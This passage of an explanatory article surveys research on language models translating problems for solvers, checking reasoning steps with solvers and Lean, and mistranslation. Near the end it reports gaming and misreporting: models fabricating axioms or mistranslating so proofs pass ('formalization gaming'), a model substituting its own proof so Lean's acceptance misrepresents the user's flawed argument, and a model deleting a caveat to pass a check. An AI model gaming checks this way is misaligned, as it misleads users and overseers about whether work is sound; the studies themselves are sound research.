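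With the worked example, even CodeLlama 13B, a small model that scored 22.1% on school arithmetic when reasoning in words, solved 35.2% of the puzzles. That is more than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33.4%) scored on the leaderboard by reasoning in words. A model can evidently translate puzzles that it could not solve by itself.

### Guessing and going back

One of the smaller puzzles that He and Wang print has three houses in a row. Eric, Peter and Arnold each live in one, each likes a different kind of book (romance, science fiction or mystery) and each has a different lunch (grilled cheese, spaghetti or pizza). There are four clues:

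1. Eric lives directly to the left of the spaghetti eater.
2. The science-fiction reader lives in house 3.
3. The mystery reader lives somewhere to the right of Eric.
4. There is one house between the pizza lover and Peter.

A solver can use backtracking, which means making a guess and going back if it fails. Clue 4 puts Peter and the pizza at opposite ends of the row. Suppose Peter is in house 1 and the pizza is in house 3. Eric must then be in house 2, since he has someone to his right, and clue 1 puts the spaghetti in house 3, where the pizza already is. The solver goes back and puts Peter in house 3 and the pizza in house 1. If Eric is in house 2, the mystery reader must be in house 3, but the science-fiction reader lives there. The solver goes back again and puts Eric in house 1. The spaghetti and the mystery novels are then both in house 2 with Arnold, and the rest of the solution follows.

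GPT-4o, reasoning in words, decided that Peter could not be in house 3 because the science-fiction reader lived there, although Peter is the science-fiction reader. It therefore put Peter in house 1 and the pizza in house 3, the guess that the solver abandons after two steps. According to He and Wang, the model tends to keep deducing and seldom tries a value to see whether it fails, so early mistakes stay uncorrected.

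Larger puzzles make this much worse. Three items can go into three houses in 6 ways, so three features allow 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 arrangements. In general, H houses and F features allow (H!)^F arrangements. (He and Wang print H! × F, which would give only 18 here.) The next table shows GPT-4o's accuracy as the puzzles grow, with about 40 puzzles of each size.

| Houses × features | Possible arrangements | In words | Prolog | Python |
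|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 216 | 37.5% | 90% | 87.5% |
| 4 × 4 | 331,776 | 12.5% | 72.5% | 75% |
| 5 × 5 | about 25 billion | 0% | 0% | 42.5% |
| 6 × 6 | about 139 million billion | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |

A solver keeps an exact record of its guesses and can undo thousands of them reliably. But it can run out of memory, which caused the zeros for Prolog. A better-written program might have avoided this.

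### What the code leaves out

EntailmentBank questions involve almost no search, and GPT-4o scored 54 points lower on them when it wrote code than when it reasoned in words. Each question comes with a list of plain statements. One question asks which measurement is best expressed in light-years, and its list includes the statements that light-years measure astronomical distances and that stars are light-years apart. Reasoning in words, GPT-4o combined these statements and answered "the distance between stars".

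In Prolog, GPT-4o turned all 25 statements into facts, including the one about the stars. It then needed a rule defining "best expressed in light-years", which none of the statements provided. The rule it wrote covers anything that measures how far an object moves, so the program would answer "distance travelled". A reader assumes that if things are light-years apart, the distance between them is best measured in light-years. GPT-4o relied on that assumption in its English answer but left it out of the code, where the fact about the stars had no effect on the answer.

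School arithmetic also depends on unstated assumptions, but fewer of them, which fits its smaller loss of 7 to 9 points. The science questions may be less difficult than the 27.4% score suggests, because GPT-4o had no worked example for them, and an example doubled its Prolog score on the puzzles. Even a doubled score would be well short of 81.8%.

For GPT-4o, then, the solver is mostly the better choice when a problem needs a large search, and reasoning in words is mostly better when the problem relies heavily on what readers take for granted.

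### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of thought, which give them room to try a guess and withdraw it. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning in words with translating the problem into code for a solver. It used 100 problems from ZebraLogic and 100 from each of three kinds of scheduling problem (calendars, trips and meetings). For four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, translation did worse than reasoning in words in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and problem set, even though the models could revise their code up to five times. For two models of the older, non-reasoning type, translation did worse in four of the eight combinations.

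Translating the trip problems for a solver did worse than reasoning in words every time, even though they are search problems with explicit constraints and ought to suit a solver. On the meeting problems, which are of the same kind, translation still did better for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

The models wrote code either for the Z3 solver or in ordinary Python, where they had to program the search themselves. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) classes the Python approach as program-aided rather than solver-aided. Python did better in 15 of 24 combinations, probably because models have seen far more of it in training.

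Amonkar and colleagues found little sign that the solver keeps its advantage on larger problems. They might have expected it to, since the work of translating a problem grows only with the length of the text, while the search for a solution can grow exponentially. In 10 of 12 combinations, Python translations of the most constrained fifth of the problems scored less than half as well as those of the least constrained fifth. Most of the wrong programs they examined contained a mistranslated constraint, and a long problem has more constraints to mistranslate.

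In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to write programs and examined the reasoning that came before the code. Although the prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, they usually solved the problem in words first. On 100 ZebraLogic puzzles, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 97 answers in words that the researchers could check, all of them right, and its Z3 programs were right on 94 puzzles. Qwen3.8-27B got 91 of 95 answers right in words, but only 59% of its Z3 programs were right, largely because many of them called Z3 functions that don't exist. When Qwen wrote ordinary Python, 95% of its programs were right.

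This isn't a controlled comparison, because the results for answers in words exclude puzzles on which the model never settled on an answer. But GPT-4o scored 28.2% on the leaderboard for the same kind of puzzle. For models like these, the solver's advantage has essentially disappeared on puzzles of up to six houses. It should return at some size, because no chain of thought can be long enough for every search, but neither study uses problems that large. The studies also don't repeat the tests on large numbers or science questions, so those results apply only to GPT-4o.

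### The cost of translating

The solver usually finishes within seconds, so most of the computation goes into generating the model's tokens. In the 2025 comparison, reasoning models generally wrote fewer tokens when translating a problem for the solver than when solving it themselves, except for Qwen3 on ZebraLogic. Translation can therefore still take less computation when it is no longer more accurate.

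The saving is smaller than it could be because models still do some of the solving in their reasoning. In the 2026 study, 85% of the reasoning traces contained some solving, which took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 26,572 reasoning tokens per problem, including 6,123 on work the program was supposed to do. On ZebraLogic, the tokens spent on solving rose from 532 for the smallest third of the puzzles to 4,148 for the largest third.

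### Two answers from one model

When a model solves a problem in words and then writes a program for it, agreement between the two answers is sometimes no evidence that they are right, because the program may only print the answer the model had already reached. Of 1,791 programs that ran, 47 did this, and 19 of those printed a wrong answer.

Most programs computed the answer afresh. In 84 of these cases, the answer in words was wrong. The program gave the right answer in 32% of the 84, but in 37 it gave the same wrong answer as the reasoning. Comparing the two answers would therefore have flagged at most 47 of the 84 errors, or 56%. A misreading of the problem can affect both answers. Disagreement was also an unreliable sign of error, because the answer in words was right in at least 100 of the 147 cases where the two differed, sometimes because the problem had more than one solution.

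One remedy is to hide the specific details from the model. Amonkar and colleagues replaced every name, time and duration in the scheduling problems with a placeholder and gave the real values only to the finished program. The model could then write down the structure of the problem but had no values to solve it with. Solving in words fell by 97%, and accuracy did not drop (it rose by 2.6 points, within the margin of error). The amount of reasoning fell by 31% for GPT-OSS-120B but rose by 54% for Qwen, and much of Qwen's extra reasoning was about the values it couldn't see. The method also works only where the values separate cleanly from the structure, as they do in a timetable.

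## Checking each step of a model's reasoning

Developers can also leave the reasoning to the model and use a solver only to test it. A step checker translates a chain of thought one step at a time and tests whether each step follows from earlier steps or stated premises. It could catch a mistake such as "Charlie is at most 15", which comparing answers would miss because the mistake doesn't change the answer.

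### How VeriCoT checks a chain of thought

VeriCoT, the system of Feng and colleagues from which Charlie's case comes, treats every step in the same way:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If it has no symbol for something, such as a person's age, it declares one and tries again, up to three times.
2. The solver tests whether the formulas accepted so far contradict the new one.
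3. If they don't, the solver tests whether they imply it. If they do, the step passes.
4. If they neither contradict nor imply it, a language model looks for missing premises in the question, the source document and common sense. The system drops any that contradict the accepted formulas, and the solver tests again whether the step follows.
5. As an option, a language model judges the premises. It decides whether the document really supports them or, for common sense, whether they are acceptable.

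Charlie's chain of thought has four steps, and the first three need a premise from outside.

| Step | Premise the model supplies | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | the same statement | the question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | A person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. | common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies. | the document |
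| So Charlie qualifies in 2023. | none | – |

The third step misquotes the rule, but it passes because everyone aged 18 or younger is under 21. If the model had written "under 25", the document's rule would not have implied the step.

A chain of reasoning passes only if every step does. Otherwise the system identifies the faulty step and reports one of three faults. A step is contradicted if the accepted formulas rule it out, ungrounded if the model finds no premises that would support it, and untranslatable if the model can't express it in the formal language. "Charlie is at most 15" should count as ungrounded rather than contradicted, because the formulas set no minimum age.

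### Passed answers and the rest

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 400 ProofWriter questions, 340 biomedical questions (BioASQ) and 367 questions about American tax law (SARA). They report how many chains of reasoning passed and how often those chains had the right answer, but not how often failed chains did. On ProofWriter, 75.8% of all answers were right, and 42.5% were right with a chain that passed, so 33.3% were right with a chain that failed. Since 54.8% of chains failed, the failed chains had the right answer about 61% of the time.

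| Questions | Chains that passed | Right answers among these | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | about 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | about 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | about 79% |

On ProofWriter, when a chain passes the check, that is good evidence that its answer is right. Chance could explain the gaps on the other two datasets, where only about 86 and 56 chains passed.

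If VeriCoT were used to detect wrong answers, the same figures imply that it would flag 89% of the wrong answers and 44% of the right ones on ProofWriter. On the tax questions, it would flag about 90% of the wrong answers but also about 84% of the right ones, so flagging 85% of the answers at random would work almost as well.

But VeriCoT tests individual steps, and some of the right answers it flags do include faulty ones. One ProofWriter question asks whether the mouse visits the rabbit. The text states that the mouse eats the tiger, and three rules lead from there to the answer. The tiger visits the mouse because the mouse eats it, the mouse is big because something visits it, and big things visit the rabbit. Claude reached this answer but also claimed that no other animal eats anything. The argument doesn't need that claim, and it is false, because the text also states that the rabbit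 eats the dog. VeriCoT reported the claim as ungrounded but didn't report a contradiction, because it hadn't translated the sentence about the rabbit and the dog into logic. It translates a sentence only when a step needs it, and no step had needed that one.

*Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a plainer example. GPT-3.5 had to judge whether the statement "Fiona is not big" was true. It correctly derived that Anne is big, which has no bearing on Fiona, and then gave the right answer. A model that guesses on true-or-false questions is right half the time on average, so a right answer is weak evidence that the steps were sound.

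### Premises that the model supplies

When Feng and colleagues turned off the search for premises, the pass rate fell from 45.2% to 3.3% on the ProofWriter chains, from 25.3% to 2.9% on the biomedical questions, and from 15.2% to 0.6% on the tax questions. Most of what the solver accepts therefore depends on premises that a language model chose.

This is less of a concern on ProofWriter, because the text of each puzzle contains all the facts and rules, and the model mainly has to translate the ones that a step relies on. In the mouse example, the model supplied eight premises. Five came from the text, and the other three stated that the mouse, the tiger and the rabbit are different animals.

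The model may start from a step and then supply a premise to support it, and almost any step follows from a suitable premise. If the document contained no rule about benefits, the model could add "everyone born in 2005 qualifies", and the solver would accept Charlie's conclusion. The solver rejects a premise only if it contradicts what the solver has already accepted. A pass therefore means that the conclusion follows if the listed premises are true, but a mistake in the reasoning can remain as a false premise.

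The list of premises is easier to check than the chain of reasoning because the premises are short statements in plain words. But in VeriCoT the checker is again a language model. It judged that the documents supported 93.5% of the premises taken from them in the tax cases, and that 83.9% of the common-sense premises were acceptable, which means it rejected about one in six of the latter.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for evidence outside the model, using the Z3 solver to test whether a step follows and a web search to test factual claims. In their example, a model claims that the Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1992 and subtracts that from 2025. The solver can confirm the subtraction, but only the search can show that the launch was in 1990. The system also flags a claim when sources conflict or when it finds none, and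 leaves a person to decide. Flagging these claims should catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

A premise that the model supplies can also expose an error. One of the biomedical chains stated that connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and concluded that large drug molecules could pass. The model supplied the premise that these drug molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and the solver found the contradiction. A reader could easily miss the error, because the chain never mentions the drugs' weight.

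*VeryTrace* describes a way to keep the translator from favouring the reasoning it translates. A model first extracts the facts and constraints from the problem without seeing the chain of thought, so a violation in the chain can't lead it to leave out a constraint. On small planning puzzles, this method had a success rate of 94.67%, compared with 88.44% for translating everything at once. It gained one problem out of 30 in contest mathematics and lost about a point on questions about family relationships, which have few explicit constraints to extract.

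### Revising until the chain passes

Feng and colleagues also sent the fault reports back to the model and asked it to revise its reasoning. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. The number of wrong answers whose reasoning passed rose from about 11 to about 24. The pass rate rose by 8 points on the biomedical questions and 10 on the tax questions, while accuracy rose by 0.6 and 1.4 points. All three changes in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, so the revisions made the reasoning easier to verify without clearly improving the answers.

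In one of the tax cases, for example, the model wrote that there might be jurisdictional implications because the employer was American. The formal language had no way to express "might", so VeriCoT reported the step as untranslatable. The model then deleted the remark, and the chain passed. The answer didn't depend on the remark, but someone getting tax advice might have wanted to see it.

Passing chains may be more useful as training material. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on chains from Claude that had passed, and it answered 51.1% of the ProofWriter questions correctly, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen chains. The gain on the biomedical questions was 1.2 points. These differences are again small, though both favor the chains that passed.

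### Checking while the model writes

VeriCoT waits for a complete chain of thought. LogicTrack, the system of Hu and colleagues, tests each step before the model writes the next one, so that later steps don't build on a mistake. The model has to write every step in three parts: the premises it uses, any background assumptions, and the new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates them, Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows, and the step receives a score:

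score = λ × (premises acceptable) + (1 − λ) × (conclusion follows)

The weight λ is a number between 0 and 1. The premises score 1 (acceptable) if they come from the text or from reasonable common sense and can all be true together, and 0 otherwise. The second part scores 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if the premises refute it or the translation doesn't run, and a value in between if the solver can't decide.

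If a step scores below 0.8, or lowers the chain's average below 0.5, the model receives a description of the fault and rewrites the step up to twice. If every attempt fails, LogicTrack keeps the highest-scoring one and moves on, so a finished chain can still contain steps that failed the check.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of questions. The table gives some of the results, with the figure before LogicTrack first.

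| Model and questions | Right answers | Unverified steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ProofWriter | 54.27% → 79.90% | 37.45% → 23.82% |
| GPT-5-nano, ProofWriter | 100% → 99.50% | 24.59% → 21.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 79.31% → 77.59% | 75.63% → 27.79% |
| GPT-4o-mini, LogiQA (reading comprehension) | 61.93% → 54.55% | 46.26% → 16.05% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASC (school science) | 84.93% → 75.34% | 44.65% → 16.30% |

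GPT-4o-mini got 51 more answers right out of 199 on ProofWriter. GPT-5-nano got one fewer right and Gemini two fewer, which are differences too small to mean much. Across all 56 combinations of model and question set, the share of unverified steps fell in 52, but accuracy rose in 29, fell in 18 and stayed the same in 9.

### Does better verifiability mean better reasoning?

A step that fails the check can still be correct. Before LogicTrack was applied, GPT-5-nano answered every ProofWriter question correctly, yet a quarter of its steps failed the check. Gemini correctly answered 99% of the ProntoQA questions about invented characters, yet 64% of its steps were unverified. Some of these steps may have been faulty, but it is hard to believe that most were. GPT-4o-mini translated the steps for every model, and it may have failed to translate some sound steps because of how they were written.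 If so, a lower share of unverified steps after retries may only mean that the new sentences were easier for GPT-4o-mini to translate.

The measure also favours LogicTrack because the solver check that guides its retries is also used to score it. To show that the reasoning itself improved, people or other models would have to grade the steps separately.

Hu and colleagues trained models to backtrack without the solver, and the results are another reason for doubt. The table compares averages over the eight sets of questions.

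| | Llama 3.1 8B, right answers | Unverified steps | Mistral 7B, right answers | Unverified steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.1% | 41.7% | 49.6% | 37.9% |
| With LogicTrack | 56.8% | 18.7% | 52.8% | 24.8% |
| After training, no solver | 68.1% | about 43% | 63.1% | about 46% |

LogicTrack made the steps far more verifiable but improved the answers only slightly. Training improved the answers a lot, although the steps became slightly less verifiable. Much of that improvement may come from practice with similar questions, since the training examples came mostly from the same collections as the test questions. Even so, the verifiability of the steps and the quality of the answers clearly don't rise and fall together.

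### The cost of the retries

These experiments compare LogicTrack with a single chain of thought from the same model. LogicTrack adds calls to translate and judge every step, and more calls whenever a step fails. Hu and colleagues didn't let the original model spend the same amount of computation on fresh attempts and a vote. In Mirzaei's tests of seven other methods, none reliably beat that alternative, so some of LogicTrack's gain may come from having more tries.

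In a test on 272 of the tax questions, Hu and colleagues first used LogicTrack to score only the premises, without checking whether the conclusion followed from them. GPT-4o-mini's right answers rose from 164 to 193, and to 199 when the solver's verdict on the conclusion also counted. Llama 3.1 8B's right answers rose from 144 to 174 with the premises alone and to 173 with both. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came without testing whether the steps followed, although the solver still checked that the premises could be true together.

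Hu and colleagues also compare LogicTrack with LogicReward, an earlier method that uses a solver to choose training data. On Llama 3.1 8B, LogicTrack was right 57.7% of the time and the LogicReward model 43.4%. But the original Llama scored 55.1%, only 2.6 points below LogicTrack, so beating LogicReward doesn't show much here.

### The same steps, judged by a prover and by models

Zheng and colleagues compared how a theorem prover and language models judge reasoning steps. They collected 10,830 answers from ten models to questions from ProntoQA, ProofWriter and FOLIO. GPT-4o translated the premises and the reasoning into formal logic, and the prover Vampire labelled each step true, false or unknown given the premises. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged the same steps in natural language. Three of the researchers labelled the steps in 600 of the answers by hand.

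The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the three labels, and 100 is perfect. For each label, F1 combines the share of steps with that label that a judge finds and how often the judge is right when it uses the label.

| Questions | Prover | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 94.3 | 47.8 | 61.3 |
| ProofWriter | 91.2 | 49.4 | 42.4 |
| FOLIO | 84.4 | 45.2 | 37.6 |

The average behind this large gap gives a rare label as much weight as a common one, so a few mistakes about false steps can lower it a lot. The gap therefore doesn't mean that the models missed half the errors. Zheng and colleagues also report that the models often rejected correct steps when the inference was implicit or took several stages, and confused "false" with "unknown". Much of the prover's advantage thus comes from avoiding false alarms.

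The prover also had help from the answer key, which the models did not. If its verdict on the final conclusion disagreed with the key, GPT-4o translated the problem again, up to three attempts in all. A user with a new question couldn't do this, because they would have no answer key. Even with these retries, the system failed on about 32% of the FOLIO answers, whose language is closest to ordinary English.

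A smaller test comes closer to measuring how many errors a formal check catches that a model misses. Zheng and colleagues took 200 correct ProntoQA proofs and removed key steps from 100 of them. GPT-4o accepted 11 of those 100 as complete and DeepSeek-R1 accepted 13, while the prover-based system accepted at most 2. It caught at least 9 of the 11 proofs that GPT-4o wrongly accepted (82%) and at least 11 of DeepSeek-R1's 13 (85%). These rates are high, but they rest on a few planted faults in sentences such as "every gorpus is a zumpus", which GPT-4o translates almost perfectly. The models were also judging altered textbook proofs, not their own mistakes.

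Zheng and colleagues' prover tests each step against the original premises, regardless of the reason the model gave for it. If a model wrote that Charlie is at most 15 and so under 21, the prover would accept "under 21" because it follows from his year of birth, even if "at most 15" were wrong. LogicTrack tests each step using only the premises and assumptions listed for it, which is closer to testing the argument as written.

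*VeryTrace* compares its method with a model's check of its own work. In one condition, Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking answered the questions and did all the translating and auditing. In another, the same model used Chain-of-Verification, in which it wrote questions about its draft answer and used them to correct itself.

| Questions | No check | Own check | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (30 problems) | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
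| Planning a robot's route | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% |
| Family relationships in stories | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

The mechanical checks helped most in planning, where a program can track the robot's position after every move. In the stories about families there was little to calculate, and the model's own check did just as well. In mathematics, the two methods' scores differed by one problem. VeryTrace also allowed up to five rounds of checking and repair, so part of its lead may again come from extra computation.

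### Mathematical steps in Lean

A step checker for mathematics can use Lean, whose language can express far more than a typical solver can handle. *VeryTrace* mentions one such system, Safe, which translates a model's reasoning into Lean after the model has written it. Each step becomes a small theorem, which a program or another model tries to prove.

Suppose a model writes "x² = 9, so x = 3". The theorem would be that every real number whose square is 9 equals 3. Someone can prove in Lean that this is false, since −3 is also a solution. But if the problem stated earlier that x is positive, the step is correct, and a translator who leaves out that condition causes a false alarm.

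An accepted proof is strong evidence that a step is correct, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it is wrong, because the step may just be hard to prove. A solver's "unsat" and "unknown" results differ in much the same way. Even an accepted proof doesn't show that the model's own reason for the step was good, because the prover may have reached the same result in another way.

The usual alternative is a learned step grader, often called a process reward model. Developers train it on steps that people or other models have marked as right or wrong, and it then scores each new step. It can grade steps that are awkward to put into Lean, such as "by symmetry, we may assume that a is smaller than b". But *VeryTrace* notes that these graders need a lot of training data and work best in the field they were trained on. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a step is correct. A grader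 might well accept "x² = 9, so x = 3" because so many correct solutions contain that line.

The two methods can be combined by having a grader score every step and Lean test those that are easy to state formally. Lean would add more if many of the steps that the grader wrongly accepts are easy to state formally.

### Proofs that need no translation

Translation can introduce errors into all these tests, so a step may fail because it was mistranslated. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) avoids this by having models write formal proofs themselves. Its collection of tests, ProofGrid, uses a notation for natural deduction, in which every line is a premise, a temporary assumption or the result of applying a named rule to earlier lines. For example, a proof might derive "q" from "p or q" and "not p". The notation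 is simple enough to explain in a short prompt, and a program can check the proof directly.

The problems use abstract symbols, so a model can't rely on knowledge of the world or be swayed by a believable conclusion. The checker ignores small slips in notation, such as a misplaced symbol, and finds the first logical error.

Models that score similarly on final answers can score very differently on these tests. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 87.6% and 91.5% on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems with short answers. On one of ProofGrid's basic proof-writing tasks, they scored 35%, 49% and 94%, respectively. On a harder task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. These models are from 2025, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou report very rapid progress among the 24 models they tested, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models now.

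They found that models often write a proof containing a faulty inference and then reject the same inference when shown it by itself. The models evidently could recognise these errors but didn't do so while writing the proof. Asking the model about each step separately could therefore catch some of the errors that a formal checker catches, which fits the gain that Barkallah and colleagues got from splitting proofs into modules. The checker is still the better option in this notation, since it applies the rules without error and needs almost no compute. In ordinary prose, which has to be translated before a formal check, asking about one step at a time may be an easier way to find the same mistakes.

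## Errors in translating an argument into formal language

Most of the translation mistakes described so far, like the missing line about Charlie's age, cause false alarms. A mistranslation can also let a bad argument pass. People are less likely to notice this, because a successful check gives them no reason to look further.

### A wrong proof that Lean seems to confirm

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They wrote a faulty proof of the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claims that the polynomial has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and that neither factor is negative for these values of x.

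The theorem is true, but the proof contains two errors. First, it factors the polynomial incorrectly. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the proof's factorization gives −1. Second, the last step is wrong because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

A user gave this proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument in Lean code that Lean would accept. The model returned a proof with the correct roots, and Lean correctly accepted it, since the theorem is true and the new proof is valid. But Lean never checked the user's proof, and a user who saw only that the code had passed could easily conclude that the original argument was right.

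A model can also replace a correct proof with a different one. In another example, the theorem is that if you multiply a symmetric matrix by itself and add up the diagonal of the result, the total is never negative. A symmetric matrix is a square table of numbers that stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped. The user's proof first changes coordinates so that every entry off the diagonal is zero. GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof skips this step, because the total is already the sum of the squares of all the entries. The Lean proof is simpler, but it doesn't show whether the user changed coordinates correctly.

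The usual procedure encourages such substitutions. A model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and no step compares that proof with the original argument. If the original contains an error, the model can succeed only by changing the argument.

How much of an argument must be translated faithfully depends on the purpose of the check. Checking that a theorem is true requires faithful translations of only the theorem and the definitions it uses. Checking that a conclusion follows from stated premises requires faithful translations of the premises and the conclusion. Checking the argument as written requires a faithful translation of every step, and the translation of the cubic proof did not meet this requirement.

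A step checker like those in the previous section could have caught the error, because no one could prove in Lean that x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² for every x. The two examples come from single exchanges with a chatbot, so they don't show how often models make such substitutions.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that their solutions can break down in finite time, and released it as a paper and as Lean code. The paper is 166 pages long, and according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe it is correct but find it very hard to read. A formal version is especially valuable when a paper is this hard to read, provided it follows the same argument.

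Bastounis and colleagues compared the two versions and found that they differ in places. One difference is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns an operation N that measures how fast a function F changes in a fixed direction. The lemma limits how large the result can be when N is undone:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest absolute value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order m, and C and K are constants that may depend on m. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper's estimate uses m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean estimate uses m + 5, so it is weaker.

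The difference comes from how the two proofs add up an infinite series after splitting F into waves. Undoing N can magnify a wave of frequency k by a factor of about k. In the paper, four extra derivatives supply a factor of 1/k⁴, which leaves terms of about 1/k³, and in two dimensions these add up to a finite total. The Lean code uses one derivative to cover the magnification and then applies a general result that uses four more, for a total of five. This weaker estimate is enough to reach the final theorem because the functions in the Lean theorem have derivatives of every order. The paper's argument is short enough to check by hand and appears to be right, but the Lean code doesn't confirm it.

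The other difference is in a bound on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses to show that a solution is unique. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between two solutions, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and the two bounds are hard to compare. The paper also relies here on a published theorem that the Lean proof doesn't need, so if the paper had misapplied that theorem, checking the Lean proof would not reveal the error.

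Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but argue that the paper still needs ordinary peer review. In their abstract, they go further and suggest that this kind of check "may offer no confidence" in the written argument. That is too pessimistic for a case like this one, because the Lean proof rules out any error in the paper that would make the theorem false (assuming the kernel has no bug) and confirms the paper's lemmas that match the Lean code.

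OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's German radio report *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs, and that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution. If there are two proofs, the theorem is secure, but the proof that mathematicians are trying to read has not passed a formal check, while the other has.

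Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that the team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of checking. When asked, GPT-6 Astra identified each of the two differences in just over three minutes. This suggests that models could help with such comparisons, although the researchers had told it where to look and that they suspected a mistranslation. They don't report how it responds to passages that match.

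### The impossibility theorem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. In their example, a textbook defines n as the smallest whole number (counting 0) for which a certain equation has no solution in whole numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark is trivial if r exists, but r does not always exist. The equation x + y − n = 0 has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution, and the textbook has not defined any number r.

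Lean can still accept a translation of the remark because of a default value that isn't in the textbook. Its function for finding the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the remark becomes (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1.

A translator that always avoided this mistake would have to determine whether there is a smallest n for which the equation has no solution. The theorem is that no program can do this for every equation of this kind with at least nine unknowns besides n. This is because, for any program, there is such an equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. So that smallest n exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

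Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. The question about n is harder, because no program could always answer it even with an imaginary device that solved Turing's problem. Bastounis and colleagues make the question harder without limit by building definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there is". So no translator can always give either a faithful translation or a correct report that none is possible.

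The theorem applies only to a translator that must always answer and never be wrong, not to one that may reply "I can't tell." It also covers an infinite family of texts constructed to be difficult, and gives no estimate of how often translation fails on contracts, contest proofs or ordinary textbooks. Textbook authors, for example, usually show that a number exists before they use it. Turing's halting theorem has a similar limit, since programmers often prove that a particular program stops.

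The result also depends on treating the remark as untranslatable if r doesn't exist. Bertrand Russell proposed a different reading in 1905, on which "the present king of France is bald" claims that France has exactly one king and that he is bald, so it is false. On this reading, the textbook's remark claims that there is a smallest n without a solution and that the resulting r satisfies the identity. A program can write this claim down for any equation without knowing whether n exists. If n doesn't exist, the claim is false and nobody can prove it in Lean. The hard question of whether n exists is then settled in the proof, where a mistake can't produce a false pass.

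### Mistranslation on ordinary problems

Experiments on ordinary problems show that models often mistranslate even when a correct translation is possible. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) examines programs that models wrote to solve combinatorial problems. In 837 cases, a program returned a solution that broke the real constraints. The researchers checked 750 of these by hand, focusing on the problems where such failures were most common, and every case they examined was a mistranslation of the problem text. In 16% of the failures, the model had apparently matched the text to a familiar problem before reading it properly.

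Asking the model to repair its code doesn't help much when the code runs but describes the wrong problem. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) points out that the repair step in systems such as Logic-LM responds only to error messages. Code that runs produces no error message, so the system leaves it unchanged.

More worryingly, models might mistranslate an argument in whatever way makes a proof succeed. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this. They define formalization gaming as producing an unfaithful formalization that allows a proof a faithful one would not have allowed, whether or not the model intends to.

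They sort translation errors into four groups, illustrated here with Charlie's case.

| Kind of error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | The rule is reversed: a child who qualifies is under 21 and lives with a parent. | A good argument fails. |
| Fabrication | "Charlie qualifies" becomes an axiom. | The conclusion passes without any argument. |
| Omission | The rule loses the condition about living with a parent. | Children who live alone also qualify. |
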